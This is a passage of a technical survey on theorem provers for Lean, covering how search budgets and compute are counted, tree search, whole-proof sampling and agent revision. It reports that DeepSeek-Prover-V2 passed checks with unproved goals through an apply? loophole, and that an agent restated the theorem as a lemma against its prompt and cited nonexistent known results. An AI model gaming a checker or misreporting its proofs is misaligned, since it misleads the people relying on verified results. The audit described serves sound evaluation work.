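Most papers report search effort as a sample budget, the number of model generations allowed per theorem. Budgets from different papers may not be comparable, because one generation can be a single tactic or a whole proof.

### Three ways to count a budget

Xin and colleagues compare provers of several kinds and count their budgets by three rules:

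| Kind of prover | How the budget is counted | Example | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples whole proofs | proofs | 3,200 | a complete proof |
| Best-first search | searches × tactics per expansion × expansions | 64 × 32 × 100 = 204,800 | one tactic |
| Other tree searches | searches × model generations | 16 × 6,400 = 102,400 | in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the rest of a proof |

Two provers with nearly the same score on the miniF2F test set had sample counts that differed by a factor of 64. InternLM2-StepProver, a step-level prover from 2024, proved 54.5% of the test set by sampling up to 204,800 tactics per theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 54.9% with 3,200 whole proofs per theorem, a sample count that Xin and colleagues stress is low.

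Most of this factor of 64 comes from counting tactics for StepProver and whole proofs for V1.5. V1.5's proofs averaged 496 tokens, so 3,200 of them contain about 1.6 million tokens. If StepProver's tactics were about ten tokens long, roughly the length of the steps in Thor's training data, 204,800 of them would contain about 2 million. By this estimate, StepProver wrote only about 1.3 times as much text.

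The proof assistant's work is harder to compare. If every whole-proof check starts a new process and spends ten seconds loading Mathlib, 3,200 checks take about nine hours of processor time. With Mathlib already in memory and one second per proof, they take less than one hour. At a tenth of a second each, 204,800 tactic checks take about six hours. Which prover needs less processor time for checking therefore depends on how its developers run Lean, which the sample budget doesn't show.

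Tokens plus checking time would be a fairer measure of search effort. It should count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and give more weight to tokens from larger models. Both tokens and checking time are easy to log and are defined the same way for every kind of prover.

A budget is also only an upper limit. REAP allows 32 searches of 8,192 simulations per theorem. In the final test on miniF2F, Wang and colleagues recorded 5.99 million tactic checks, an average of about 24,500 per theorem. The median theorem needed only 257, or eight per search, so a small number of hard theorems accounted for most of the checks. Even if all the checks had gone to the 49 theorems that REAP failed to prove, each search would have made about 3,800, or some 640 batches of six, far below the limit of 8,192 simulations. Unless most samples were duplicates that Lean never checked, the limit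 overstates the number of model queries more than tenfold.

### Measured costs

A few papers report hardware time. Jiang and colleagues used about 60 hours on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to run their language model on 1,000 Isabelle theorems. Thor used about 50 TPU-hours and proved far more theorems. Per theorem proved, the language model alone used about 9 TPU-minutes and Thor about 5. These figures leave out the processors that ran Isabelle and Sledgehammer, so they understate the total computation, especially for Thor.

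REAP's full miniF2F test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 processor cores. That is 24 GPU-minutes and 10 core-hours per theorem, or 44 GPU-seconds and 18 core-minutes per search. A separate model that picks library facts for the prompt used about 9% of the GPU time.

AlphaProof uses far more compute. Kripner and Straka estimate that its training on variants of a problem took 500 TPU-days per problem. Its tree search alone used 12 TPU-hours, a thousandth of that.

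| Prover | Compute per theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (2022) | 3.6 TPU-minutes | 39.0% of PISA |
| Thor (2022) | 3 TPU-minutes | 57.0% of PISA |
| REAP (2026) | 24 GPU-minutes and 10 core-hours | 79.9% of miniF2F |
| AlphaProof, tree search alone (2025) | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% of miniF2F, corrected edition |
| AlphaProof with training on variants (2025) | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% of miniF2F, corrected edition |

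The chips come from different generations, so these figures are good for orders of magnitude only.

### Diminishing returns

Wang and colleagues ran REAP on miniF2F with five limits on the size of each search, always with 32 searches per theorem:

| Simulations per search | Theorems proved, of 244 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 188 |
| 1,024 | 191 |
| 2,048 | 194 |
| 4,096 | 194 |
| 8,192 | 195 |

A sixteenfold increase added seven theorems, and the last two doublings together added one. Running more searches per theorem also helped little. With 8,192 simulations each, eight searches proved 191 theorems and 32 proved 195.

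AlphaProof gained more from the same increase on harder material. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark of research-level statements in Lean, including a fixed set of 100 that are not open problems. A slightly improved AlphaProof proved 43.1% of these 100 in single searches of 1,000 simulations, which used about 0.05 TPU-hours each, and 48.7% in single searches of 16,000 simulations, which used about 0.8 TPU-hours each. Both scores are averages over ten runs with standard deviations of about one point, so the 5.6-point gain is well beyond the variation between runs.

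Because budgets grow by such different factors, the gain per doubling is a convenient way to compare them:

| Prover and benchmark | Increase in budget | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-StepProver, miniF2F | 1 to 64 searches | 48.8% to 54.5% | 1.0 |
| Evariste, Metamath test set | 8 to 32 searches | 65.6% to 72.4% | 3.4 |
| AlphaProof, *Formal Conjectures* | 1,000 to 16,000 simulations | 43.1% to 48.7% | 1.4 |
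| REAP, miniF2F | 512 to 8,192 simulations | 77.0% to 79.9% | 0.7 |

One would expect a steady gain per doubling if theorems differ enormously in difficulty. Going from 32 to 64 attempts hardly changes the outcome for a theorem that the prover proves in one attempt out of five, because the prover has almost certainly found a proof already. For a theorem with a 1 in 2,000 chance per attempt, the probability of success rises only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra attempts matter most between these extremes. At a 2% chance per attempt, success rises from 48% to 73%. Each doubling therefore mainly adds proofs of theorems in one band of difficulty, and REAP's flat curve suggests that few miniF2F theorems lie in the next band.

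Training improved REAP much more than search did. At the full budget, the model proved 152 theorems before reinforcement learning and 195 after it. This one-time training took 60 A100-days, as much compute as fifteen full-budget miniF2F tests at four A100-days each.

The critic helped little in comparison, adding two theorems and shortening proofs by about one tactic. The test probably understates its contribution, because Wang and colleagues switched the critic off only at the end, after it had guided the searches throughout reinforcement learning. Evariste's score fell further without a critic, but Meta's researchers had also removed it from training.

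### What training costs

When a prover learns from its own proofs, search can use most of the training compute. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* reports that the Lean version of Evariste used 232 GPUs, 200 to run proof searches and 32 to update the model. Each of the 200 also had 48 CPU cores for Lean, or 9,600 in all. The totals in GPU-days do not include these cores.

Returns diminish here too. After one day and 230 A100-days of compute, Evariste proved 38.9% of the miniF2F test set. After seven days and 1,620 A100-days it proved 40.6%, a gain of four theorems. A third run, which also practised on the validation set's statements, used 1,360 A100-days and reached 41.0%.

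| Prover | Training compute | miniF2F test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, Lean version (2022) | 2,000 A100-days | 36.6%, 64 searches |
| Evariste (2022) | 1,360 A100-days | 41.0%, 64 searches |
| NanoProof (2026) | about 14 A100-days | 50.8%, 16 searches |
| REAP (2026) | 60 A100-days, reinforcement learning only | 79.9%, 32 searches |
| AlphaProof (2025) | 80,000 TPU-days, plus 100,000 to translate problems into Lean | 97.7%, corrected edition |

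NanoProof's figure follows from Kripner and Straka's estimate that Evariste used 1,260 A100-days of compute and NanoProof about a ninetieth of that. The saving looks enormous, and much of it is real, but newer provers also build on other teams' work. NanoProof practises on problems that others had already translated into Lean, whereas AlphaProof's largest use of compute was doing its own translation.

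Provers that start from a general language model depend on even more earlier computation. Kripner and Straka point out that the reported budgets of systems such as BFS-Prover exclude the training of the underlying model, which took on the order of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At the peak speed of an A100, that is about 37,000 GPU-days. REAP also starts from a ready-made model, though a smaller one. Users of these provers can ignore that training, but it matters for claims that one search method is more efficient than another.

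### How training moves the cost into Lean

Reinforcement learning made REAP's searches much smaller. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the model, all with the same budget. The tree sizes and proof lengths below are averages over the 151 theorems that all three proved, and the other rows cover the whole test:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After four stages | After five stages |
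|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved, of 244 | 152 | 191 | 195 |
| Nodes in the successful tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Tactics in the proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Tactics checked | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Tactics accepted by Lean | 58.1% | 61.3% | 35.0% |
| Median time per check | 12 ms | 15 ms | 43 ms |
| Total checking time | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

The mean search tree shrank twentyfold from the first version to the last, and the median fell from 901 nodes to three. Lean checked about a quarter as many tactics, but the average check took almost five times as long (0.48 seconds, up from 0.10), so total checking time rose by 15%. Checking time per theorem proved fell slightly, from 4.6 hours to 4.1.

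The checks are slower mainly because the tactics are longer. Among tactics of 64 to 127 characters, the last two versions had nearly the same acceptance rate and the same median time for accepted tactics (47 ms). But the last version wrote far more long tactics, and a quarter of the steps in its proofs used `<;>`, which runs one tactic on every goal that another leaves, compared with 3% before reinforcement learning.

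The training signal encourages combining operations in one tactic because it penalizes each tactic by one unit, however many operations the tactic contains. Checking the tactics takes more work, but the policy seems to have reduced the GPU work of generating them, since its fewer, longer tactics add up to about half as much text, judging by the medians.

Wang and colleagues suggest penalizing execution time or token use in future training. Evariste's training already did something similar. When its searches found several proofs of a Lean theorem, the model learned from the one that took the least processor time, whereas in Metamath it learned from the one with the fewest steps. The HyperTree experiments did not compare the two rules in Lean, so it is unclear how much processor time the Lean rule saves.

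### LEVER: choosing what to expand by price

The searches so far favor branches that look likely to lead to a proof or that look unexplored. *LEVER*, by Jain, Yao and colleagues at Columbia University (October 2026), bases each choice on the expected cost of finishing the proof. In each of its large expansions, a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, works on a goal in a conversation with access to Lean and returns either a complete proof or a decomposition, meaning a proof that relies on lemmas still to be proved.

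LEVER estimates the remaining cost of every goal in dollars. A decomposition costs the sum of its open lemmas, and a goal costs as much as its cheapest decomposition. Money already spent counts for nothing, because no later decision can recover it. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Start at the theorem and follow the cheapest decomposition of each goal, going into all of its lemmas.
2. If a goal has no decomposition yet, ask the model for one.
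3. If a goal has one, compare its remaining cost with the estimated cost of starting that goal afresh. Ask for a new decomposition only if the old one is more than 1.85 times as expensive.
4. Have Lean check the new work, estimate the price of each new lemma, and update the costs of the goals above.

The option to start afresh plays the same role as DT-Solver's virtual node, except that its value is a price. The same language model makes the first estimate by reading the goal and choosing one of seven price ranges. It chose the right range for 34% of the test goals and was within one range for 75%. These estimates account for less than 1% of LEVER's spending.

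The margin of 1.85 reflects how much the cost of a goal varies between attempts. Without a margin, the search would keep abandoning good decompositions because of noise in the estimates. As results come in, LEVER corrects the estimate for a goal:

$$\hat V = \exp\left(\frac{n\ln V_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln v_i}{n+k}\right)$$

V₀ is the first estimate, v₁ to v_k are the costs of the k decompositions so far, and n is the number of attempts the first estimate counts as. With n = 1, a first estimate of $0.20 and one decomposition that cost $0.45 give a new estimate of $0.30. A failed attempt has no cost to average, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by 1.85 instead.

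LEVER applied this rule to a Putnam problem from 1972. The model estimated the cost of proving the whole theorem at $0.72, which set the threshold at 0.72 × 1.85 = $1.33. The first decomposition left three lemmas with a total estimated cost of $1.54, so LEVER dropped it without working on any of them. The second left two lemmas with a total estimated cost of $0.91, so LEVER kept it and proved both. The whole proof cost $1.75.

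Jain and colleagues tested LEVER on 80 Putnam problems against an agent from NearAI that writes and revises a proof in one long conversation. Both used the same model and had $3 per problem. An unsolved problem counts as $3 in the average cost:

| | Problems solved | Average cost | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NearAI's agent | 64 of 80 | $1.44 | 42.0 million | 0.36 million |
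| LEVER | 77 of 80 | $0.95 | 17.9 million | 0.62 million |

LEVER generated more text than the single-conversation agent but cost less, because the agent resends its growing history to the model at every turn. At the prices in the paper, input accounts for over 80% of the agent's cost. Counting only generated text would have made LEVER look more expensive.

Part of the 34% saving depends on the table's assumption that 90% of all input is cached. Providers charge about a thirtieth of the normal price for cached input, which is input they have recently processed. In practice, more than 90% of the single conversation's input gets this discount. With the discounts each system received, LEVER cost 16% less than the single conversation and solved 77 problems against 69.

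The test doesn't show how much the pricing rule contributes, because Jain and colleagues did not test a version of LEVER that kept the short separate conversations for each lemma but used a simpler rule for choosing goals. They attribute the saving to those conversations, and say that cases like the 1972 problem are rare. The sample may also favour LEVER, since they chose problems that had been expensive for NearAI's agent, although that agent had eventually solved all of them. The dollar figures cover only the language model, and REAP's results suggest that a search that saves tokens can still give Lean more work.

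Extra money can also go towards improving the proof, rather than raising the chance of finding one. LEVER can add a charge for each Lean token in the proof, or for each library theorem cited from outside the subject of the problem. On 20 problems with a limit of $4.50, a charge of $0.10 per outside theorem cut such citations by 42% compared with the NearAI agent's proofs, at an average cost of $1.85. Asking the agent to rewrite its finished proofs cut these citations by 33% and cost $2.88, including the original proof. Rewriting was better for length, shortening proofs by 31% for $1.83, while LEVER shortened them by 21% for $2.59. Local edits can often shorten a long proof, but avoiding an outside theorem may require a different argument, which is easier to choose before the proof is written.

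## Does tree search do better than sampling whole proofs or letting an agent revise them?

When a model writes only short tactics, best-first search usually proves a few more theorems than independent attempts with the same budget. But in 2024, a prover that explained each step before taking it proved more theorems with independent attempts.

### When the model writes out its thoughts

In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a step-level prover for Lean to write a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic. Human Lean proofs rarely record such reasoning, so they gave GPT-4 about 50,000 proof states, each with the tactic the human author had used, and had it write a thought that could lead to that tactic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results and then ran two rounds of expert iteration.

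One experiment compared two methods, each limited to 1,600 tactics per theorem. Best-first search expanded 50 proof states and sampled 32 tactics for each. The other method made 32 independent runs of up to 50 tactics, sampling again after a rejected tactic but never returning to an earlier proof state.

| Model | Best-first search | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 28.7% |
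| Fine-tuned on tactics only | 30.7% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on thoughts and tactics | – | 32.8% |
| The same, after expert iteration | – | 34.8% |

On the miniF2F test set in 2024, Lin and colleagues found that best-first search solved three or four more problems than independent runs when the model generated no thoughts. When the model did generate thoughts, best-first search did so badly that the team used independent runs for their main results. Thoughts still improved the score after one round of expert iteration, which was 34.0% with them and 30.7% without.

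Lin and colleagues blame the way their search ranked steps, which was by the average log-probability of each step's tokens, including those of the thought. A thought is usually longer than a tactic and can be worded in many ways, so this score mostly measures how predictable the thought's wording is. Suppose a thought has 50 tokens and a tactic has 10. If the thought is unusually worded (probability 0.6 per token) and the tactic is nearly certain (0.95 per token), the average is −0.43. If the thought is routinely worded (0.8) and the tactic is a guess (0.5), the average is −0.30, so the search expands the step with the guessed tactic first.

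The probability that the search needs is the total over every thought t that could precede tactic a at state s:

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,p(a\mid t,s)$$

A search has only the one thought that the model wrote, which may account for a tiny part of this sum. Independent runs avoid the problem because they rank nothing. A critic that reads only the resulting proof state should avoid it too. The independent runs also kept Lean's feedback, because the model read the actual proof state before every thought.

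### Provers that reason through the whole proof

Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, all from 2025, omit the checks between steps as well. Each writes a complete proof in one output, usually after a long stretch of reasoning. When Vamshi and Yang ran small versions of the three, an attempt averaged about 10,000 tokens, compared with 496 for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. At that length, a model can try an approach, find a problem and switch to another before it writes any Lean code. A single sample can therefore include some of the exploration a search tree would do, but Lean checks nothing until the end. Goedel-Prover-V2 can also revise a failed proof after reading Lean's errors.

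Vamshi and Yang's runs give comparable scores for the small versions:

| Whole-proof prover | miniF2F test set | PutnamBench (659 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 65.1% with 64 proofs | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 78.2% with 256 proofs | 10 with 128 proofs |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 84.7% with 256 proofs | 22 with 128 proofs |

The best systems do far better than these. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *MA-ProofBench* that Seed-Prover, which they class as an agent system, solved all of miniF2F. Among tree searches, BFS-Prover-V2 with its planner solved 95.1%, and AlphaProof solved 97.7% of the corrected edition. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) call both miniF2F and PutnamBench saturated.

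These scores can't show which method is best, because the published results use different budgets, models and editions of the benchmark.

Sampling whole proofs still does badly on harder material. Pu and colleagues wrote 200 Lean statements in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. With eight proofs per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 16% of the undergraduate half and 5% of the doctoral half. The best specialised prover, the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 6.9% and 0.4%. The two main causes of failure were incomplete proofs and hallucinations about Mathlib, such as citing a theorem that the library does not contain. A model that could look up names and read Lean's errors might avoid many of these hallucinations, but Pu and colleagues did not test agents or tree search.

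### The same model with three methods

Vamshi and Yang's experiment, from August 2026, is the closest to a fair test. They kept the model fixed and gave sampling and their tree of ordinary-language plans the same number of complete proofs. These are the miniF2F scores, averaged over five runs:

| Proofs per problem | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, sampling | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, sampling | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tree |
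|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.4% | 84.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| 128 | 83.9% | 86.3% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% | 78.2% | 82.6% |

They also ran Prover Agent, which uses Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs, with the same two models and 260 proofs. It reached 86.2% with Goedel-Prover-V2 and 81.7% with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. With both models, tree search did best, followed by revision and then sampling. Tree search led revision by only about two problems out of 244.

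With Goedel-Prover-V2 and 128 proofs per problem, tree search solved 36 PutnamBench problems, while sampling whole proofs solved 22. At 32 proofs per problem, tree search also used about a third fewer tokens, even counting those for the plans and the critic. Proofs written from a plan averaged about 6,400 tokens, compared with 9,900 for proofs written without one, probably because the prompt already contained part of the reasoning.

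A further test measured how much of the gain comes from working in rounds. With 16 plan steps in a single round and two proofs for each, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 82.1%, slightly less than plain sampling. With four rounds of four steps, it solved 84.2% and took 1.5 times as long. With sixteen rounds of one step, it solved 84.3% and took 2.8 times as long. With four rounds, the search can use earlier scores and still run most of the work in parallel.

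One ablation is hard to explain. Rewarding plans by the critic's score alone, without the share of proofs that Lean accepts, lowered the Goedel-Prover-V2 score from 84.2% to 81.6%. But that share stays at zero until the problem is solved, so the two versions should solve equally many problems. The ablation may have changed something else, or the published description may omit an important detail, so it is still unclear what produces the tree's gain.

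### Why a success count needs an audit

Lean has a tactic called `sorry` that closes any goal without proving it, so that people can leave gaps in unfinished work. A file that uses it still compiles, but with a warning. Evaluations therefore usually count a proof if it compiles without that warning.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes gets past this check by using `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that fits the goal. In certain circumstances, `apply?` leaves the goal unproved and Lean doesn't report the gap. DeepSeek's researchers documented this in Lean 4.9.0, and Vamshi and Yang found that it still happened in version 4.15.0.

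Lean keeps a record of the assumptions behind each theorem, and a user can ask for it:

```lean
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
#print axioms wrong
```

Lean replies that `wrong` depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` uses to close a goal. The record shows the gap whichever tactic caused it. Vamshi and Yang ran this command on every proof that compiled, for all three provers. Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs on PutnamBench failed:

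| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 proofs | 13 | 9 |
| Tree, 32 proofs | 27 | 16 |
| Sampling, 128 proofs | 18 | 10 |
| Tree, 128 proofs | 44 | 25 |

Before the audit, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with tree search seemed to have the best result on the benchmark, solving 44 problems to Goedel-Prover-V2's 36. After the audit, it was well behind. The tree's lead over sampling at 128 proofs also fell from 26 problems to 15, although the tree still solved about 2.5 times as many.

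False proofs made up similar shares of the successes at 128 proofs (44% for sampling and 43% for tree search), so this experiment provides little evidence that tree search favours them. A longer search still gives a prover more chances to find a flaw in the checker. If the prover then trains on its own successes, it will learn to exploit the flaw.

### LEAP: a graph of goals and lemmas

Many agents of 2026 combine revision with some form of search. LEAP uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training in Lean. It works on one goal at a time:

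1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to Lean's errors.
2. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them. Only the lemmas may still lack proofs.
3. Lean checks the sketch, and a separate query to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
4. If both checks succeed, LEAP stores the decomposition and continues with its lemmas. If a decomposition looks hopeless, LEAP goes back and tries another.

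LEAP represents goals as OR nodes and decompositions as AND nodes, as in an AND-OR tree. But it stores them in a graph, so two decompositions can share a lemma and LEAP needs to prove it only once. The model may also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but a later one might. LEAP rejects any addition that would make the dependencies circular.

Kung and colleagues tested it on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that they had formalised. The whole-proof baselines had 128 attempts per problem, and LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent with Lean tools, had two runs each:

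| System | Basic (30 problems) | Advanced (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, whole proofs | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole proofs | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP with a plain tree | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP with the graph | 83.3% | 56.7% |

With the same Gemini model, LEAP's plain tree did much better than Numina-Lean-Agent. This comparison favours LEAP, because Numina-Lean-Agent normally runs on Claude, and Kung and colleagues adapted it to Gemini. With a graph instead of a tree, LEAP solved three more problems in the Basic set and five more in the Advanced set, which is encouraging but rests on few problems.

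They also tested revision alone on the Basic set, with one first attempt and up to 20 revisions. Gemini solved 11 of the 30 problems this way, compared with 6 when it had 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved two with revision and three with independent attempts. A specialised prover may be worse at using error messages, though with so few solved problems the drop could be due to chance.

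The review in step 3 matters because Lean accepts useless decompositions. In one failed run on a problem from the 2025 Putnam contest, the agent unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma, then folded them again and proposed the original goal as the next lemma. It repeated this until the budget ran out. LEAP failed on this problem in eight runs without the reviewer and found a proof in two runs with it. Kung and colleagues tested this on only one problem, and an exact check for repeated goals would have caught this particular loop.

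LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and a system from the company Axiom each solved all 12 problems from that contest, while whole-proof sampling with Gemini or Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved none. LEAP's reported running time totaled 822 minutes, against 2,682 for Axiom's system and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, but Kung and colleagues note that this is not a controlled comparison because the models and settings differed.

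### Getting an agent off a bad track

An agent that keeps revising one proof can stay with a bad idea for a long time. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* reports five repair runs from each of ten failed proofs of the same theorem, with up to 32 revisions per run. Some of the failed proofs usually led to a correct proof within a few revisions, and others rarely did.

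Their prover therefore starts with two candidate proofs, one from a general-purpose model (GPT-5-mini) and one from a specialised prover (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B). A language model compares the two proofs and their errors, and keeps the more promising proof. A revision then replaces the current proof only if it wins the same kind of comparison. After a set number of rejected revisions in a row, the program asks both models for fresh proofs and starts again from the better one.

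The prover proved 12.8 percentage points more of the theorems from seven real Lean projects than the two models did on average when each sampled 32 proofs, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. Part of the gain comes from mixing the models, since pooling samples from both beat either model alone. The prover, which follows a fixed rule for when to restart, also beat an agent that could see all its earlier candidates and choose whether to sample a new proof or repair an old one.

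Yao's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tried to fix the same problem with tree search. Yao calls the problem anchoring, because once an agent has begun with one strategy, its later turns tend to extend that strategy. Each of the 423 test tasks requires a model to write a program in Lean and prove that it meets a specification. In the baseline, a model works in one long conversation, where it can search Mathlib and submit code to Lean.

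In the first tree, each node is a partial proof. A parent agent sends out several subagents, each with different advice and five turns. When they report back, the parent can adopt one of their partial proofs as the new starting point or undo an earlier choice. In the second tree, each node is a whole conversation. The parent sends out one subagent for up to ten turns, then either resumes that conversation or starts a new one.

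| Method, 50 model calls per task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Tokens per task, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 95.0% | 57.0% | 52,000 |
| Tree of partial proofs | 67.8% | 49.6% | 75,000 |
| Tree of conversations, first version | 81.8% | 49.9% | 57,000 |

The tree of partial proofs did badly because each new subagent started without the results of earlier library searches. GPT-5.4 subagents made about 11 searches per submission, compared with 5 in the long conversation, and submitted only about one proof each before their turns ran out. Letting the parent resume old subagents didn't help, but saving the whole conversation did, and with GPT-5.4 it closed about half of the gap.

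The results on the hardest tasks also weaken the evidence for anchoring. Yao suspected it because GPT-5.4 progressed slowly on these tasks and then suddenly improved, from 20 of 62 solved after 20 calls to 42 after 30. If the model had been stuck on bad strategies, fresh starts should have helped most here, but the tree of conversations solved 45% of these tasks and the single conversation solved 87%. Yao concludes that the tree solves more tasks of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens, while a single conversation remains better on the hardest.

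### Open Erdős problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested AlphaProof Nexus, an agent system from Google DeepMind, on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failed attempts.

They compared four agents. The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that share nothing. Each copy edits a Lean file, reads the errors, and at the end of an episode adds a comment about what it has learned, which the next episode can read. The strongest agent adds three things:

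- **AlphaProof as a tool.** Gemini can pass a gap in its proof to AlphaProof, whose tree search tries to prove or disprove it, typically with up to 400 simulations.
- **A shared store of proof sketches.** A new episode starts from a promising sketch, which may come from another copy, and also sees two others for inspiration.
- **A store of solved goals.** If any copy has already proved or disproved a goal, the others reuse the result.

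Choosing a sketch requires a score, and Lean's verdict on an unfinished proof gives little guidance. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The program turns the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, keeps the top 64 sketches and picks the one with the highest value of

$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum V}}{v+1}$$

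Here q is the sketch's rating from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the program has picked that sketch, and ΣV is the total number of picks. After 100 picks, a sketch with q = 0.9 that the program has picked 20 times scores about 1.0, and one with q = 0.5 and a single pick scores 1.5. If the ratings don't change, the program picks the weaker sketch three more times before it returns to the stronger one. Monte Carlo tree search balances good results against rare visits in the same way, but here each node is a whole draft of a proof.

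To test the value of these additions, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the other agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two hard problems, 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others in the comparison. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

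The comparison favours the strongest agent because it includes only the nine problems that agent had already solved, which rules out any problem that only the basic agent could solve. LEAP later solved the same nine, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro and without reference proofs or web search. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the advantage of the more elaborate design to shrink as models improve.

Their failures resemble LEAP's useless decomposition. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt forbade it. It also left gaps and described them as known results, but those results turned out not to exist.

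Before accepting a proof, AlphaProof Nexus checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms. These checks don't show whether the theorem says what Erdős meant. For problems 125 and 741(i), the agent first found proofs for one meaning of "density". The team then decided that a different meaning was intended, corrected the Lean statements and reran the agent, which solved both.

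### The case for trees

Tree search suits small models, which often can't write a long proof correctly in one attempt. REAP, with 1.7 billion parameters, proved 79.9% of miniF2F, slightly more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did by sampling 256 whole proofs. But much of REAP's strength came from training, and in Yao's tests the smaller model gained nothing from either tree search method. A search also can't find a proof if the model never suggests the key idea, which may be why AlphaProof failed on the Erdős problems.

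Trees can also save tokens. Vamshi and Yang's tree used a third fewer than sampling, and LEVER solved more Putnam problems than a single long conversation while using fewer tokens. Yao's results show that the saving depends on what each branch inherits. His tree of partial proofs used more tokens than the plain loop because its subagents kept repeating the same searches.

Step-level tree search also gets exact feedback at every step. If the model invents a theorem name, the search loses one tactic, while a whole-proof prover may lose thousands of tokens of reasoning. But an agent that submits its proof to Lean gets much of the same information from the error messages. Gemini solved more problems with 21 attempts using these messages than with 128 independent attempts.

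### The case against trees

The most serious objection to tree search is that simple agent loops are catching up. Tsoukalas and colleagues built their elaborate agent because simple ones had done badly on contest problems, but by the time they compared the two, the simple agent could solve every problem on the list. So far, extra structure still seems to save money on some of the hardest problems, cutting costs two- to fivefold, which amounts to hundreds of dollars. Yao found the reverse on hard programming tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't predict when a tree will help.

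Tree search can also interrupt a line of reasoning that the model would have done better to finish. This flaw comes more from particular designs than from branching itself. Yao's second tree did much better than the first because each branch kept its history, and LEAP's branches share the lemmas they prove.

Tree search also needs a score to rank unfinished work, and Lean-STaR shows how a score that looks reasonable can become useless when the model's output changes. Language models could judge the work instead, but there is little evidence that this helps. LEAP's reviewer made a clear difference on the one problem where Kung and colleagues tested it. Yao tried both a reviewer and Elo ratings on small batches of tasks, and neither changed the results by more than the normal variation between runs.

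A tree may add nothing at modest sampling budgets. At 3,200 samples per theorem, RMaxTS only matched independent sampling. Vamshi and Yang's tree was ahead with just 32 proofs, but each proof was about 13 times as long as V1.5's, and the model had a plan to follow.
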